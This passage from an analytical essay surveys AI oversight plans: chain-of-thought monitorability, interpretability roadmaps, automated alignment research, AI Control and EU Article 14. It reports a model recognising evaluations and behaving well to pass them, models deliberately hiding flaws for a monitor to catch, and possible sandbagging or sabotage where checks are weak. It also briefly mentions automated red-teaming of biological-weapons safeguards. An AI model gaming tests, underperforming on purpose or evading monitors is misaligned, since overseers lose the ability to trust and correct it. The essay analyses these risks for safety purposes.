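The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already recommended part of such a standard in January 2026. It advised developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish their results where appropriate. Published scores let outsiders notice a decline, as they did with Astra, but someone still has to decide what score is too low.

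### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal of having interpretability methods that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the long-term aim to a brain scan that would show whether a model tended to deceive people or seek power. The plan assumes that researchers can translate enough of what a model represents into human concepts to recognise such tendencies.

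Amodei had some evidence that this was possible. In one exercise, a team secretly gave a model a flaw, and several other teams worked out what was wrong with it, some of them using interpretability tools. But people had planted the flaw, so it was one they could describe. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

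The plan's greatest weakness was its timetable. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* notes the same gap.

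Amodei knew about the gap and called it a race. He proposed limiting exports of advanced chips to China so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, a two-year delay would last until 2029, which is before his earliest date for a reliable tool. Partial progress would still help, since each advance lets people diagnose more problems, but a tool that finds some problems supports a weaker claim about safety than one that finds most of them.

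### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, one leading team had given up the most ambitious version of interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, had earlier helped work out how a network does addition modulo 113. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the ambitious version is "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

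*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity and how few features they needed to do so. The researchers found it hard to say what a better score meant. They also tested a practical prediction that detectors built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, and found it largely false.

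The team now starts from a *proxy task*, an objective test that should show progress towards a real safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of bad behaviour on the usual alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers found and subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

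This is a success for partial understanding, because the ordinary tests had stopped working and a simple intervention partly restored them. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain, since the model may still have recognised some tests and the intervention may have had other effects. The researchers could also collect examples to work from, because people have the concept "this is a test".

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is a highly reliable safeguard, so developers should combine them. He used to consider interpretability highly reliable. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and interpretability misses 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, only 6 per cent get past both. If interpretability misses every model that the tests miss, 20 per cent still get through. Combining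 the methods therefore helps less when the same thing defeats both, as a model with unfamiliar concepts might.

Critics think the team has given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the test scores will crowd out understanding, because only work that beats simpler methods on a task will survive. One commenter on the team's essay points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and complains that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve the whole problem. Another replies that most progress comes from partial improvements.

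The reply seems right about reducing risk in the next few years. But proxy tasks need a target that researchers can specify, so they are poorly suited to finding out whether models use concepts that people lack. If every team chose proxy tasks, that question might go unanswered.

### Anthropic's public roadmap

Anthropic added a section on a Frontier Safety Roadmap to its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* turns the company's aims into dated goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and public policy, and includes a log of every change. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" on its many departments.

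The goal that depended most on understanding was "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the wording. By 1 October 2026, the company aimed to check its training data against the document and assess each major model's behaviour, using interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is a much lower standard than detecting most problems. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it, partly because there might not be enough time to study a new model's internals before its release.

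On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent safety reports on new models included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company no longer runs it routinely. Anthropic didn't say whether interpretability had met the standard it had set, which was to find something that behavioural tests missed.

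The alignment part of the roadmap now has no dated goal, although Anthropic promises to keep its public Constitution up to date and to publish more of its thinking. On the same page, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then. The retirement leaves outsiders with no current target to judge those audits against, a few months before a date the company takes seriously, though it doesn't show that the audits have failed.

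The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap contains public goals and no real commitments. This is fair, and Anthropic itself says the goals are subject to change. But the log is useful because it lets anyone see what the alignment goal was, when the company dropped it and what reasons it gave, while most abandoned plans leave a less complete record.

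Another of the roadmap's goals gives people a smaller part in supervision. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious conduct by staff or other AI systems. People would then depend on the AI to flag the records that deserve their attention.

### Machines that reason in human steps

Developers could try to keep human understanding possible by building only machines that reason as people do. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London company, proposed this in 2023 and called it *cognitive emulation*. For example, they wanted a system that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. It would work through a problem in steps like a person's, without copying the human brain.

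The aim was for engineers to work out in advance what a system couldn't do, based on the kinds of reasoning it could carry out. They can't do this for a large network trained only on results.

The plan assumes that human-like steps are enough for the tasks that matter, and that each step works as it appears to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic shows how the second assumption can fail, since even an ordinary step like addition may use a method nobody expected. Leahy and Alfour recognised this problem and wanted to use as few such unexplained parts as possible. Giving each part a smaller job makes it easier to test, but leaves more parts to build and check.

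Sutton's history suggests that competitors who accept unexplained methods will usually build more capable systems. OpenAI gave up accuracy to make mathematics solutions legible, which also suggests that restrictions of this kind reduce performance. Cognitive emulation could still suit tasks where reliability matters more than peak performance, such as controlling a chemical plant. As a plan for all advanced AI, it would need a way to stop other developers from taking the faster route.

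In 2023 it was only a research proposal, and leading developers have since moved in the opposite direction. Astra, for example, writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

### Handing the research to AI

If people can't work out how to supervise very capable machines, they might use less capable ones to do it. Pachocki says OpenAI's most urgent priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways to keep people involved. He argues that useful safety methods have tended to come from progress in AI itself. For instance, reading a chain of thought became possible only when models learned to reason in words.

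This approach tries to solve the problem another way, but it assumes that people either can tell good safety research from bad or already have AI researchers whose judgement they can trust. Whether people can tell the difference depends on the kind of research.

Anthropic's roadmap describes a case where people could see whether an automated system's results worked without understanding how it found them. The company had paid outsiders to look for ways past the programs that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It then built the automated system to do the same job and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of those programs. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

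A theory of how a model's values will extend to new situations is much harder to judge. Its predictions may be correct in every test people can run but fail later, when the model has more power. A misaligned AI doing this research could also do honest work wherever people can check it and produce subtly bad theories elsewhere.

In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed that developers treat a capable model as a possible saboteur. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs, some with a deliberately hidden flaw. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they considered unlikely to sabotage the work, rated how suspicious each program looked so that people could focus their limited time on the most suspicious ones. This reduces how much people have to read, but they still have to recognise the flaws. They can probably do that in a short program, but may not be able to in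 a theory of alignment.

Trust would also have to survive repeated handovers, if each generation of AI helps to align the next. If each handover has a 98 per cent chance of preserving what people care about, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

A later generation might improve the odds by noticing and correcting its predecessor's mistakes, but only if it still had the right goals. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He doesn't present automated research as a reason to race ahead, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

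### A law that requires human oversight

Some laws also depend on human understanding. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

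The article doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning step by step, so a system with a strange internal method could comply if its overseers knew when it was likely to be wrong. This makes the rule more durable than it first appears, but it would fail if a system's mistakes became too subtle for people to detect, or if people could no longer predict which cases it would get wrong. An overseer could have every power the article lists and still make the results slightly worse by correcting 28 of a machine's errors but introducing 29 of her own, as in the earlier example.

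The law accounts for part of this problem. Under it, overseers should remain aware of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches, independently of the other, both will confirm only 1 per cent. But their errors may not be independent, because a stranger who resembles a suspect closely enough to produce a false match may well fool both people.

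Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not specify how to measure its effectiveness. A regulator could compare the decisions the system makes alone with those it makes together with its overseer, on cases with known answers. If the overseer made no difference or made the decisions worse, the company would have to find another safeguard.

### A prize that requires general acceptance

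The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, approved in September 2018, a solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of rigorous examination, and be generally accepted by mathematicians worldwide. The institute may judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards devoted to the solution. If it decides to look further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem.

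The rules don't require anyone to understand the solution. Such a requirement was hardly necessary before software could certify a proof that nobody fully understood, as Lean did with Alpöge and Claude's. Mathematicians might now accept a theorem because they trust the software. Once AI can write much of the articles about a proof, those articles are also weaker evidence that people have examined it.

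The institute hasn't decided what to do. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that on 22 November the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, although dozens of people had successfully recompiled the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, later said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that the journey to "real understanding" would be long and difficult, in a statement quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

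The two-year wait no longer adds much confidence that this proof is correct, but it gives people time to explain it. Even if a suitable journal had published the proof on the last day of 2026, the institute couldn't award the prize before the end of 2028. The institute has the authority to interpret or change its rules, so it can decide whether the prize rewards a true result or one that mathematicians also understand. It would help if the institute said which, since Lean can establish that a result is true without mathematicians understanding why.

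### What a durable plan states

Plans that depend on human understanding can be worth making even if they keep running into trouble. OpenAI knows that monitorability has fallen because it planned to rely on monitorability and therefore built tests to measure it. When they introduced those tests, Guan and colleagues warned that monitorability might be fragile. A plan that works for only two years can also help people supervise the systems of those two years and give them time to develop something better.

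The main argument against such plans is that a plan can keep reassuring people after it has stopped working. A company may keep citing a safeguard because it appears in the plan, or quietly lower its standards when it misses a target. This is a good reason to make a plan's failure visible by stating its assumption, a way to measure whether the assumption still holds, a threshold, and what the developer will do when a measurement crosses it. Most of the plans and rules above leave at least one of these unspecified.

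| Plan or rule | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | Tests of monitorability and controllability | None in Pachocki's essay | Withhold scaling "as needed" |
| Amodei's interpretability goal | Share of model problems detected | "Most", by 2027 | Delay, if a lead over rivals allows it |
| DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability | Success on proxy tasks | Varies with the task | Change the method or the task |
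| Anthropic's retired alignment goal | What interpretability adds to behavioural tests | "Meaningful", by October 2026 | Publish an update |
| Article 14 | None | "Effective" oversight | Override or stop the system |
| Clay rules | Articles, conferences and awards | General acceptance after at least two years | Award no prize |

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good case for working out what a complete version would look like. The assumption might be that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without written reasoning. To measure this, developers could stop the model from writing out its reasoning and have it attempt many such attacks in a closed environment. If it failed all 300 attempts, and they were a fair sample, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate was below about 1 per cent, since

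$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The 300 failures would also mean very little if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose, so the developers would need a separate check for that, perhaps like the one Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5.

The threshold has to allow for a large increase in the next model. OpenAI's figures for controllability rose from 1.7 per cent to 16.1 and then 60.9 per cent over three models, so the odds increased about elevenfold and then eightfold. If a developer can safely accept at most 50 per cent, and the next model's odds could be ten times higher, it has to act when the current model reaches about 9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 16.1 per cent, had already passed that level, although it would have seemed well below the limit. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, so a cautious developer would leave a wider margin.

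The response needs to be something the developer can do, such as continuing to use the previous model for sensitive work, withdrawing the new one's internet access, or postponing further training until another safeguard has passed its own tests. "Improve monitoring" isn't enough, because nobody may know how. The developer should also decide in advance who can declare that the threshold has been crossed, since the people who would lose most from a delay are poorly placed to judge this.

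A company acting alone may still lose business to one with no threshold, which gives it a reason to set the threshold too high or to reinterpret the results. Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce today's voluntary commitments as mandatory safety standards. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support independent evaluators inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027 it plans to publish proposals for governments that want to control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
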